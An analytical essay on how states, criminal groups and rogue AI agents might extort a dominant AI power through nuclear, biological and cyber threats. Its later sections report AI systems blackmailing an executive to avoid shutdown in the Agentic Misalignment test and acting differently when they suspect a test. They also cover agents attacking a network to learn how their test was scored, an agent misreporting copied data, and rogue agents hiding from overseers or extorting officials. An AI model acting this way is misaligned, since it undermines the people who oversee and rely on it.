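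The warheads may be easier to catch in peacetime as well. SIPRI classes all 60 as stored rather than deployed, according to VOA's *SIPRI,북한 보유 핵탄두 추정치 50기에서 60기로 상향 조정* (2026), meaning that they need some further preparation, such as moving them to a launcher, before use. A surprise attack on a few storage sites might therefore destroy a large share of them. But an extorter chooses when to make its demand, and it would be foolish not to disperse its warheads first. The easy version of the attack is available mainly before there has been any threat, which is when it is hardest to justify. (Whether to strike at that point is a separate question.)

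A dominant power that wants to protect its allies also has to stop short-range missiles, and has less time to do it. North Korea's weapons are meant to threaten its region as well as distant targets, and interceptors that protect American cities do not defend Seoul or Tokyo.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose the small country has 50 warheads, and the dominant power's attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it destroys all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%. At 99% per warhead, it is about 61%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the dominant power would need about a 99.98% chance of destroying each warhead.

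The same calculation for larger arsenals explains why people who study great powers tend to be sceptical. The arsenal in the last row is about the size of Kristensen and Korda's estimate of China's stockpile.

| Warheads | 95% chance of destroying each | 99% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 30% | 89% |
| 620 | practically zero | 0.2% | 54% |

*Chance that no warhead survives, if each outcome is independent.*

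Interceptors improve the odds when few missiles are left. If a strike has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 warheads, 2.5 would survive on average. Firing four of today's American interceptors at each survivor would stop it about 96% of the time, if each interceptor has a 55% chance of success and the shots are independent. This raises the chance that nothing gets through from 8% to about 90%. Pimpale calls the current system grossly inadequate for the superpower war he has in mind, but on paper it looks quite useful against what remains of a small arsenal.

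The outcomes wouldn't be independent, and correlation makes complete success more likely but failures worse. If the 50 warheads sit in five depots of ten, and the attack has a 95% chance of destroying each depot, the chance that no warhead survives is 77%, compared with 8% if the outcomes were independent. The average number of survivors is still 2.5, but any failure now leaves at least ten warheads.

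An error that affects every target at once can limit how confident the dominant power should be of destroying a small arsenal. Suppose its AI learned to recognise launchers from parade photographs, but the small country has hidden its real ones in ordinary-looking lorries. The system would miss all of them. If there is a 10% chance of a mistake like this, the chance of destroying everything can't exceed 90%, however accurate the missiles are. Interceptors have the same weakness, since four that chase the same decoy are no better than one.

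Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real enemy, so a shared error might show up only after the missiles were launched. This is the best reason to take Winter-Levy and Lalwani's demand for near-certainty seriously. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese warhead. Better AI might make each part of the attack more accurate without giving anyone a way to check the whole.

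Still, how much certainty a government needs depends on what it is deciding. Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute among nuclear strategists. Some think destroying 90% of a great power's weapons is nearly pointless because the rest would still be devastating. Others, whose view US policy has long supported, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

The second view seems right for a power deciding whether to refuse a demand. In the earlier example, a launch would do harm worth 10,000 and had a 5% chance of happening, so the target would pay at most 500. If defences could stop nine-tenths of that harm, it would pay at most 50 and should turn down a demand for 100. Defences far too weak to justify starting a war could therefore still defeat the small country's extortion.

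An uncontrolled AI might settle for less certainty in either case. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued in the comments that an AI with dispersed hardware and backups could accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if it won, whereas a government that cares about its citizens could not. This assumes the AI could rebuild from what is left, which would be hard if no chip factory survived.

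### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy suggests comparing how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly the threatened country adapts. If the country adapts more slowly, a window of vulnerability opens. Something like this happened between the 1960s and 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviets were slow to respond, but the American advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike.

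A very fast improvement in AI might leave a small country's arsenal temporarily vulnerable without the country knowing. It can see a stronger power deploying satellites and interceptors, but not an AI system suddenly getting much better at reading existing images. Even then, the stronger power's armed forces would have to test the system and rewrite their plans around it, and its political leaders would have to trust it. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build what a disarming strike requires. Winter-Levy expects politics and bureaucracy to lag behind the technology, although he says nobody can know by how much.

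China could use those years to improve its own AI and protect its weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time to do this, and that a state with no AI industry can't use that time. A small country's arsenal might therefore stay vulnerable permanently. This is plausible for missile defence, where the country may run out of cheap countermeasures, but less so for a warhead hidden in an unmarked tunnel or the hold of a ship.

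Neither government would know exactly when the arsenal had stopped working, but both could see that it was becoming less effective. A small country that expects its warheads to be useless in five years has a reason to make its demands now. The dominant power has a reason to stall, perhaps by agreeing to deliver the chips over several years and then ending deliveries once its defences are ready. The small country would presumably expect this and insist on receiving all 100,000 chips by the end of the month.

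## Biological and cyber attack against a superintelligent defender

A country that no longer trusts its missiles to get through might turn to a pathogen or malicious software, which interceptors can't stop. A group that could never build a warhead might also manage to produce one or the other. How well either would work against a dominant power depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the cost of doing a given harm compared with the cost of preventing it.

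### Measuring the balance

The usual measure of the offense-defense balance comes from land warfare. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces defending it. If it takes $3 million of troops and tanks to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3:1. The cost-exchange ratio between missiles and interceptors is a similar measure.

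Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a single ratio of attacker to defender spending only makes sense if it holds at every scale, so that if $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million, $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. This is often false. A wall along half of a border, for example, gives much less than half the protection of a wall along all of it, because attackers will go around. They therefore let the balance vary with how much the defender spends. For each level of defender spending, one can then ask what ratio would give an attacker a certain level of success, or how well an attacker would do at a given ratio.

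### More spending on both sides

One of their examples is a search for flaws in software. The attacker wants zero days, which are flaws that it has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D (neither more than N), the attacker can expect to end up with

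A × (1 − D/N)

zero days. With 100 flaws and equal effort, that comes to 9 zero days if each side spends 10, 25 if each spends 50, 9 again at 90, and none at 100. Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, which has few flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in a model of ground invasions too.

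In the software and invasion models, defence eventually wins because the defender can block an attack at any one point and, with enough investment, at every point an attacker might use. Missile defence probably never achieves such complete coverage, because interceptors miss, and enough of them to form a wall would get in one another's way. If the defender fires four of today's American interceptors at each missile, about 4% of missiles get through. On average, that is 0.4 missiles out of 10 but 4 out of 100, so an arms race in which both sides expand at the same rate favours the attacker.

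A dominant power would spend far more than any extorter on finding software flaws, but this gives it little protection until it has found nearly all of them. Suppose there are 100 flaws and the dominant power has found 50. An attacker that finds two can expect one of them to be a zero day, so it needs only a twenty-fifth of the dominant power's effort. If the dominant power has found 99, the attacker has to find all 100 to expect one zero day.

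The assumption of independent searches is probably too pessimistic, however. If a terrorist group's AI can only find flaws that a much stronger AI finds more easily, the dominant power could be safe long before it had found all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked this and found that overlap between the two searches favours the defender. But their model is too optimistic in assuming that nobody adds new flaws. A power whose AI systems constantly write new software has to find flaws faster than it creates them.

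### Defending against a pathogen

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but we can ask the same questions about pathogens. For an airborne disease, the points to defend are people's lungs. A good respirator or well-filtered air can protect someone even if the pathogen is unidentified. But people take respirators off to eat and sleep, so no defender can cover everyone all the time.

A chemical weapon that gets through a gap in the defences harms only the people exposed to it, but a contagious pathogen that gets through can spread and cause an epidemic. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 when it released the chemical weapon sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

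Contagion also helps the defender, who can stop an outbreak without protecting everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once the defender cuts transmission by more than two-thirds. Filtered air that halves transmission and respirators that halve it again would be enough, because each infected person would then infect only 0.75 others on average (3 × ½ × ½). A disease that spreads to ten others would require a cut of more than 90%. So there may well be a range in which defence wins in biology, and imperfect protection could be enough to reach it.

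The attacker needs a dangerous organism, the skill to handle it, equipment, materials, and enough time to work undetected. AI can help most directly with knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much it helps. It reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on standard tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the best language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off.

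Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The trial was too small to rule out a real benefit from language models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with language models got further through most of the tasks, and a later pooled analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

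But these were novices using models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A trained microbiologist or a state weapons programme would already have the practical skills the participants lacked, and newer models may give better advice. The trial is decent evidence that a chatbot didn't give most untrained people a virologist's skills in 2025, but weak evidence about the actors most likely to threaten a dominant power.

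### What intelligence can speed up

The defender has to notice the outbreak, slow it down and eventually treat or vaccinate people, and AI would speed up some of these steps much more than others. Detection should improve a lot. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes software that recognises pathogens in genetic data, plans where to sample sewage to catch outbreaks sooner, and picks out mutations that might escape immunity. But software can't find a pathogen where nobody collects samples, and the review warns that surveillance is uneven and reference databases are incomplete.

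Designing a drug or vaccine may become the quickest step. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that countries also need to be able to validate, manufacture and deploy what their models design. More factories would increase output, and better simulations might shorten trials. But researchers would still have to wait to see how volunteers' bodies respond, and everyone vaccinated afterwards would have to wait for their immune system to react.

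Suppose cases double every four days and a vaccine takes 100 days to design, test, make and distribute. In that time, cases would double 25 times, turning one case into more than 33 million. If respirators and filtered air lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become 32 over the same period. In the first months, even a superintelligent defender would therefore gain more from having these protections in place than from designing a vaccine within hours.

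Barriers to infection depend mostly on manufacturing and stockpiling, which a rich defender can fund. If a reusable respirator cost $50, 400 million would cost $20 billion, a fifth of the $100 billion demanded in the earlier example. Improving the air in most buildings would probably cost more and take years. The defender has to make both investments before an attack, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that governments have long been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise.

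Published assessments tend to give the attacker the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that cures would lag behind new pathogens, which multiply before anyone can respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. These assessments seem right for today's world, in which few buildings have good filters and most people don't own a respirator, but they are less convincing for a power that had spent ten years preparing.

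Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses, would be harder to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues report that leading researchers have called for a halt to work on them because they could evade immune defences. Vaccines might therefore do little. Filters and respirators should still work, since they don't depend on the immune system recognising the bacteria, but they wouldn't protect crops or wild animals. Such bacteria would be extremely difficult to create, so a small group is unlikely to make them for now.

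### Software the defender controls and software it doesn't

A dominant power can search its own software for flaws before anyone else sees the code. Murphy and Stone (2025) describe an early example in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, in which Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release. They think the best-equipped companies might one day have AI agents do this for all the software they rely on.

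Most organisations can't do this. Murphy and Stone describe a large group of "trailing-edge" organisations that rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. A British government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. This neglect used to be fairly safe, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled people to attack them, but AI can do much of the skilled work. Hendrycks and colleagues add that operators of power and water systems sometimes can't install updates at all, because the equipment has to run continuously or the software's developer has gone out of business.

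We can add uninstalled fixes to the model of zero days. Suppose the dominant power finds 99 of the 100 flaws in the software that runs its water systems, but the operators install only 60% of the fixes. About 41 flaws stay open, and an attacker that finds five of the 100 can expect about two of them to work. Finding the last flaw would hardly change this, but installing every fix would leave only one flaw open.

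AI models became better at cyberattacks very quickly in 2026. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. In April, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

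By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

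The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms, so the models weren't tested against a superintelligent defender. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

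The result is therefore better evidence about neglected systems than about a dominant power's own networks. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also expects open-weight models to match the newest models during 2027.

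Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. A dominant power could go further and pay to replace those systems. Its AI might write the new software in days, but a person or a robot would still have to visit every pumping station. The power could also stockpile spares of equipment such as large transformers, which can take years to replace. It could plausibly reach the range where defence wins for its own software soon after gaining a large lead in AI. Reaching that range for everything its population depends on would take much longer, and an extorter can choose which system to threaten.

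### Which weapons suit an extorter

A weapon that is effective at killing people can still be a poor way to obtain 100,000 chips. An extorter has to convince the target that it has the weapon, and it has to be able to hold back if the target complies. It also has to consider how using the weapon would affect its own side, and whether the target could trace the attack.

| | Nuclear warhead | Contagious pathogen | Cyberattack |
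|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of possession | A test is convincing | Hard to give without helping the defender | Possible, but may cost the extorter its access |
| Control over the damage | Good until launch, and the number of warheads sets a limit | Almost none after release | Often good, and sometimes reversible |
| Harm to the extorter's own side | Mainly retaliation | Retaliation and infection | Mainly retaliation |
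| Attribution | Usually clear for a missile | Often unclear | Often unclear |

A nuclear threat is the easiest to prove, because a country can test a warhead and other governments will detect the explosion without learning how to stop the next one. A group that reveals enough about a pathogen to convince the dominant power also helps it start developing tests and vaccines. A hacker who demonstrates access to a power grid prompts the defender to look for the way in, which much better AI might find within hours. An extorter can safely reveal less to a stronger defender, which makes bluffing easier and makes it harder for an extorter with a real weapon to convince anyone.

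Cyberattacks give an extorter the most control, because the extorter can start small and stop when the target pays. A cyberattack may do far less damage than a nuclear strike, but the threat is easier to believe. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a launch that would do harm worth 10,000 justified paying up to 500. A cyberattack that would do harm worth 1,000 justifies the same payment if the target thinks the extorter is 50% likely to carry it out. An extorter who releases a contagious pathogen can't limit the epidemic to a chosen size or call it off afterwards.

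An epidemic would also reach the extorter's own people. If the dominant power has respirators, filters and vaccine factories and the small country doesn't, most of the deaths could be in the small country. A contagious pathogen is therefore a poor weapon for most states. It would be more useful to a group whose members are willing to die, or to a rogue AI agent, which can't fall ill. But it would be little use against an uncontrolled AI that neither cares about people nor needs them.

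Being hard to trace helps an extorter only up to a point. It reduces the risk of punishment, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* lists the loss of confident attribution as one way deterrence could fail. But the extorter has to make a demand and receive something, and anyone can claim an anonymous attack. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted cyberattack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still couldn't reach many of its online services, and the government hadn't said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If three groups had each demanded money to end the attack, the government would have had to work out which of them, if any, could end it. An extorter can also stay anonymous more easily if it wants a change of policy than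 if it wants 100,000 chips, which somebody has to collect.

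## Open-weight models and rogue AI agents as extorters

A group without its own AI industry can still attack with a capable model by downloading an open-weight one. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that no one monitors. A company that finds criminals using its closed model can at least ban their accounts.

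A dominant power would therefore still face every model published before its rise, including its rivals'. It could try to control the hardware instead. The largest open models need specialised chips, which a power that dominated chip production could probably track. But smaller models can run on gaming computers, and finding all of those would be much harder than guarding a few hundred datacentres. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year.

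### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In October, however, Epoch put the cyber lag for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

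These figures may overstate how capable the open models are. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the real gap is closer to eight months than four. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its tests to get the most out of them.

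### Why the gap could grow

Today's lag is short even though open developers have much less computing power. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released the previous August, scored 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about 6.6 × 10^25, roughly eleven times as many.

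Better algorithms alone probably don't explain this. If they tripled what developers got out of each unit of computing power every year (an illustrative figure), developers would still need about 2.2 years to make up an elevenfold shortfall. Open developers can also read published research, hire experienced staff and use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

A dominant power could cut off most of that help by keeping its research secret and its best models private. If it also had a thousand times as much computing power as anyone else, followers who relied on better algorithms alone would need more than six years to reach its present level, and it would have advanced further by then.

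The gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If closed models improved ten times as fast, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 80 points instead of 8. By comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months apart, differ by only 24 points.

However, an old model can still be dangerous after it falls further behind. A model that can break into a neglected water system today will still be able to do so when the dominant power's AI is a hundred times better, unless someone has secured the system. Its users can also train it further or give it better tools. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The fixes showed where the flaws were, so the model didn't have to match the best closed ones. A dominant power that publishes its fixes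 would have the same problem until it could install them everywhere at once.

The dominant power can also download these models. It could test which attacks each one makes possible and defend against those first. Weaker defenders benefit too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replied that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

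### Extortion with AI help

Criminals already use AI to extort money, mostly from companies and public services. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from potentially 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid, usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and gave them two or three days to decide.

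Claude also read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. In Sechser's model, demands go wrong because the extorter has to guess the target's limit, and an extorter that has seen the target's accounts has much less need to guess. AI might therefore make extortion both more expensive for victims and more likely to succeed, though Anthropic doesn't say how many of these victims paid.

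By 2026, AI agents were doing more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI agents for nearly every step. Others claimed they could remotely control the current in an energy company's car chargers, a small step from threatening data toward threatening infrastructure. A separate Russian-speaking actor sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data, from either the victim or other buyers.

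People still made the main decisions in the best-documented cases. Members of the Aur0ra ransomware gang kept control of breaking in and deploying the ransomware but left much of the work in between to AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). In a September attack on British schools, a person apparently picked the objectives and an agent carried out the steps, according to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*.

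The most automated attack also shows how an AI agent can be a bad extorter. In June 2026, an agent working for a criminal whom the security firm Sysdig calls JadePuffer broke into a company's systems, encrypted 1,342 settings and left a ransom note. Sysdig describes this as the first ransomware attack that AI ran from end to end, although CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* notes that a person chose the victim and set up the servers. The agent never saved the encryption key, so, as The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) points out, paying couldn't have recovered anything. The agent also deleted whole databases that it claimed to have copied, but Sysdig found no sign that it had copied them.

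If such mistakes became common, victims would have less reason to trust any AI-run extorter, including competent ones.

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products or AI, which benefit from the publicity of reporting a "first". The sums are also tiny compared with a dominant power's wealth. So far AI has mainly made extortion easier, so one person can threaten many more targets. That could be a constant nuisance to the dominant power's population without anyone threatening the power itself.

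### When the agent wants something for itself

A rogue AI agent would choose its own victims and keep the proceeds. To survive for long, it would need computing power, money for what it couldn't take, and a way to stay hidden. Human criminals' agents already get all three from their victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes one designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It ran on other people's AI models, so those people would pay for the computing and its operators would be harder to identify. It could also install software that mines cryptocurrency. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's AI account to run attacks for about three weeks.

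Theft on this scale might keep an agent running, but heavy use eventually appears on somebody's bill. If a dominant power owned most of the world's chips and watched them closely, there would be little spare computing power to steal. An agent that wanted much more would have a reason to demand it rather than steal it.

Collecting a ransom would be awkward for a rogue agent. Chips have to go to a building, which the dominant power could then find. If the agent used computing time in the dominant power's own datacentres, the dominant power could inspect it or switch it off. Money is easier to receive, but somebody has to be willing to sell the agent what it needs. Like any extorter that wants to stay hidden, an agent might do better with demands that involve no delivery. It could ask the dominant power to stop hunting it, to keep a particular AI system running or to abandon a planned monitoring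 programme. It could use public information to check whether some of these demands had been met, but it would be hard to verify that the hunt had stopped.

The agent could threaten a cyberattack, or a pathogen if it could persuade people to make one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites early evidence that models can deceive their overseers, persuade people and potentially replicate themselves. It notes that AI companies, in their own policies, take seriously the possibility that such abilities combined could cause "large-scale devastation". This concern is about future systems. A less ambitious agent could threaten to publish secrets, or the weights of a dangerous model if it had obtained them. The agent would lose little by publishing, so the threat is easy to believe, but it couldn't use the same secret again.

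An agent that the dominant power still relied on, for example to run part of the power grid or handle officials' email, could do more damage than one hiding on stolen computers. The dominant power's lead in AI wouldn't help much against an extorter that was part of that lead.

### Bargaining with copies

An agent with many copies is harder to punish. Suppose it values everything it has at 1,000, spread evenly over 100 copies, and the dominant power will delete any copy that makes a threat. The agent would lose only 10 by making one threat. The extorter in the earlier example expected to gain 25, so deleting one copy wouldn't deter it. A purge with a 5% chance of destroying all 100 copies would be a bigger deterrent, because the expected loss would be 50.

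This assumes that the agent regards its copies as interchangeable. An agent that mainly wants to achieve some goal might do so, since another copy can carry on with the work. One that cares about its own continued existence might fear deletion as much as a person fears death. (Whether the threat of punishment would work on either is a separate question.)

Finding every copy of a model could be harder than finding every warhead, because there may be far more copies than warheads. If the dominant power had an independent 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, it would have about a 0.004% chance of finding them all. But a method that recognises one copy's weights or behaviour might also recognise the rest. A stored copy also can't do anything until somebody runs it, which takes hardware.

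It's also unclear whether an agreement with one copy would bind the others. If each of 100 copies independently has a 1% chance of breaking a deal, the chance that all of them keep it is 37%. Or suppose the negotiating copy can make commitments for only half of the copies that might attack. If removing the whole threat was worth 500 to the dominant power, as in the earlier example, it should now pay at most 250. The dominant power may not know what fraction of the copies the deal would cover, because a copy could claim to speak for a thousand others that don't exist.

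Copies might still be more reliable than a human faction. Two copies with the same weights and the same information should usually reach the same decision, so one copy's consent is evidence about what the others would do. That evidence gets weaker as the copies accumulate different memories, and it's very weak if somebody has retrained some of the copies.

The dominant power could copy a rogue agent too. If it captured one copy, it could run thousands of simulated standoffs and measure how often the agent carries out a threat (q in the earlier inequalities). If the agent was built on an open-weight model, the dominant power could start with the downloaded weights. But the agent might behave differently if it realised that the standoff wasn't real.

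### Testing whether models blackmail

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a small-scale test of extortion by AI agents. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email assistant at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned from the firm's emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The model could send emails without approval.

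Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to behave this way made the threats less common but didn't eliminate them.

This is extortion by the earlier definition, since the executive would otherwise have kept his secret. The model was also about to be shut down, and an agent that expects deletion has very little to lose, much like a terrorist group with no territory.

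Lynch and colleagues accept much of the objection that the setting was contrived. They had deliberately left the models few good options and put the compromising information next to the news of the shutdown, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model might have treated the affair as a plot element and continued the story in the expected way.

As a partial check for play-acting, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, but in only 7% of those in which its output described it as a test. This makes play-acting a less convincing explanation, although a model's stated beliefs may not drive its behaviour.

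*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that none of Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Better training may well be the reason, but the models may also have recognised the scenario, which is now famous. The Opus 4 result suggests that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The improvement also does not change the copies of DeepSeek-R1 that people have already downloaded.

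None of these models threatened a government, but the scenario suggests that an agent could extort individual officials instead. Even if a dominant power has a firm policy of refusing every demand, one of its officials might quietly change a setting to protect a secret. An agent with access to enough email could approach such officials one at a time.

### Agents acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. There were no reports that they demanded anything.

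The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate on an attack, as an extorter made of many copies would have to. It is much weaker evidence about bargaining, since nobody had a chance to accept or refuse a demand. About 500 of the agents didn't take part, though some may never have had the opportunity. Even so, anyone who had negotiated with one agent would have been unwise to assume that the other 1,199 would honour the deal.

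## How a weaker actor makes its threat believed, and how often such threats work

Anyone negotiating with the small country has reason to doubt that it would launch its missiles, because doing so would end in its own destruction. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, puts the problem of making such a threat credible at the centre of nuclear strategy.

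However, in the earlier example, a 5% chance of a launch was enough to justify paying, so the small country only has to convince its target that there is a small chance it will launch. It can try to do this in several ways.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution, which Powell builds on, was to make threats that leave something to chance. Leaders who do this threaten to keep a dangerous situation going, in which a launch might happen without anyone at the top deciding on it. A government that would never choose certain destruction may well accept a 1% risk of it to get something it badly wants.

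For instance, the small country could fit its warheads to missiles and send them out on the roads with crews who can fire without a code. If there is a 1% chance each week that a crew misreads a radar screen and launches, the chance of a launch within ten weeks is nearly 10%. The dominant power can end the danger by sending the chips, and the small country can end it by standing down. In this kind of contest, called brinkmanship, each side has to decide each week whether to keep waiting for the other to give in.

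Unlike an ordinary threat, brinkmanship puts the extorter at risk even when it succeeds. If the dominant power gives in after five weeks, the small country has already run a 5% risk of destruction.

Powell stresses that brinkmanship doesn't require recklessness. States usually dislike raising the risk, but they may dislike backing down more. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the Cuban missile crisis, which found that leading American officials thought a nuclear war could start without a calculated decision by either side. They accepted some risk of this and deliberately used it to pressure the Soviets.

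The threat requires a real possibility of accident. Scholars disagree about whether new nuclear states would have more accidents than the superpowers did, but Powell finds nobody who thinks the risk is too small to matter. An extorter benefits from a reputation for poor control over its weapons, so it would have a reason to refuse if the dominant power offered to share its early-warning data to prevent a mistaken launch.

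### Small attacks, machines and madmen

An extorter can also carry out part of its threat, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests. The small country might destroy one remote military base and keep the rest of its warheads in reserve. This would show that it was willing to use them, and the dominant power would still have cities to lose. But it might prompt a government that had been hesitating over a disarming strike to launch one. Carrying out part of the threat doesn't help an extorter with a contagious pathogen, or one who can act only after the dispute is over.

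The small country could also hand the decision to a machine that launches unless the chips arrive by the end of the month. The dominant power would have to know that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off. Otherwise, it could withhold the chips and wait for the country's leaders to back down.

An automated threat is much harder to arrange for extortion than for deterrence. A machine that retaliates only has to detect nuclear explosions, but one that enforces a demand has to verify that 100,000 working chips have arrived. It can't accept 60,000 chips and a trade deal instead unless its designers anticipated that offer. A dominant power with much better AI might also trick it into registering a delivery that never happened.

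Delegating the launch decision to people is simpler. If each of 50 missile crews could launch on its own authority, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so during the standoff, the chance of at least one launch would be about 5%. The crews wouldn't have to be fanatics to create this risk. But if the leaders lost contact with some of them, paying might not end the danger.

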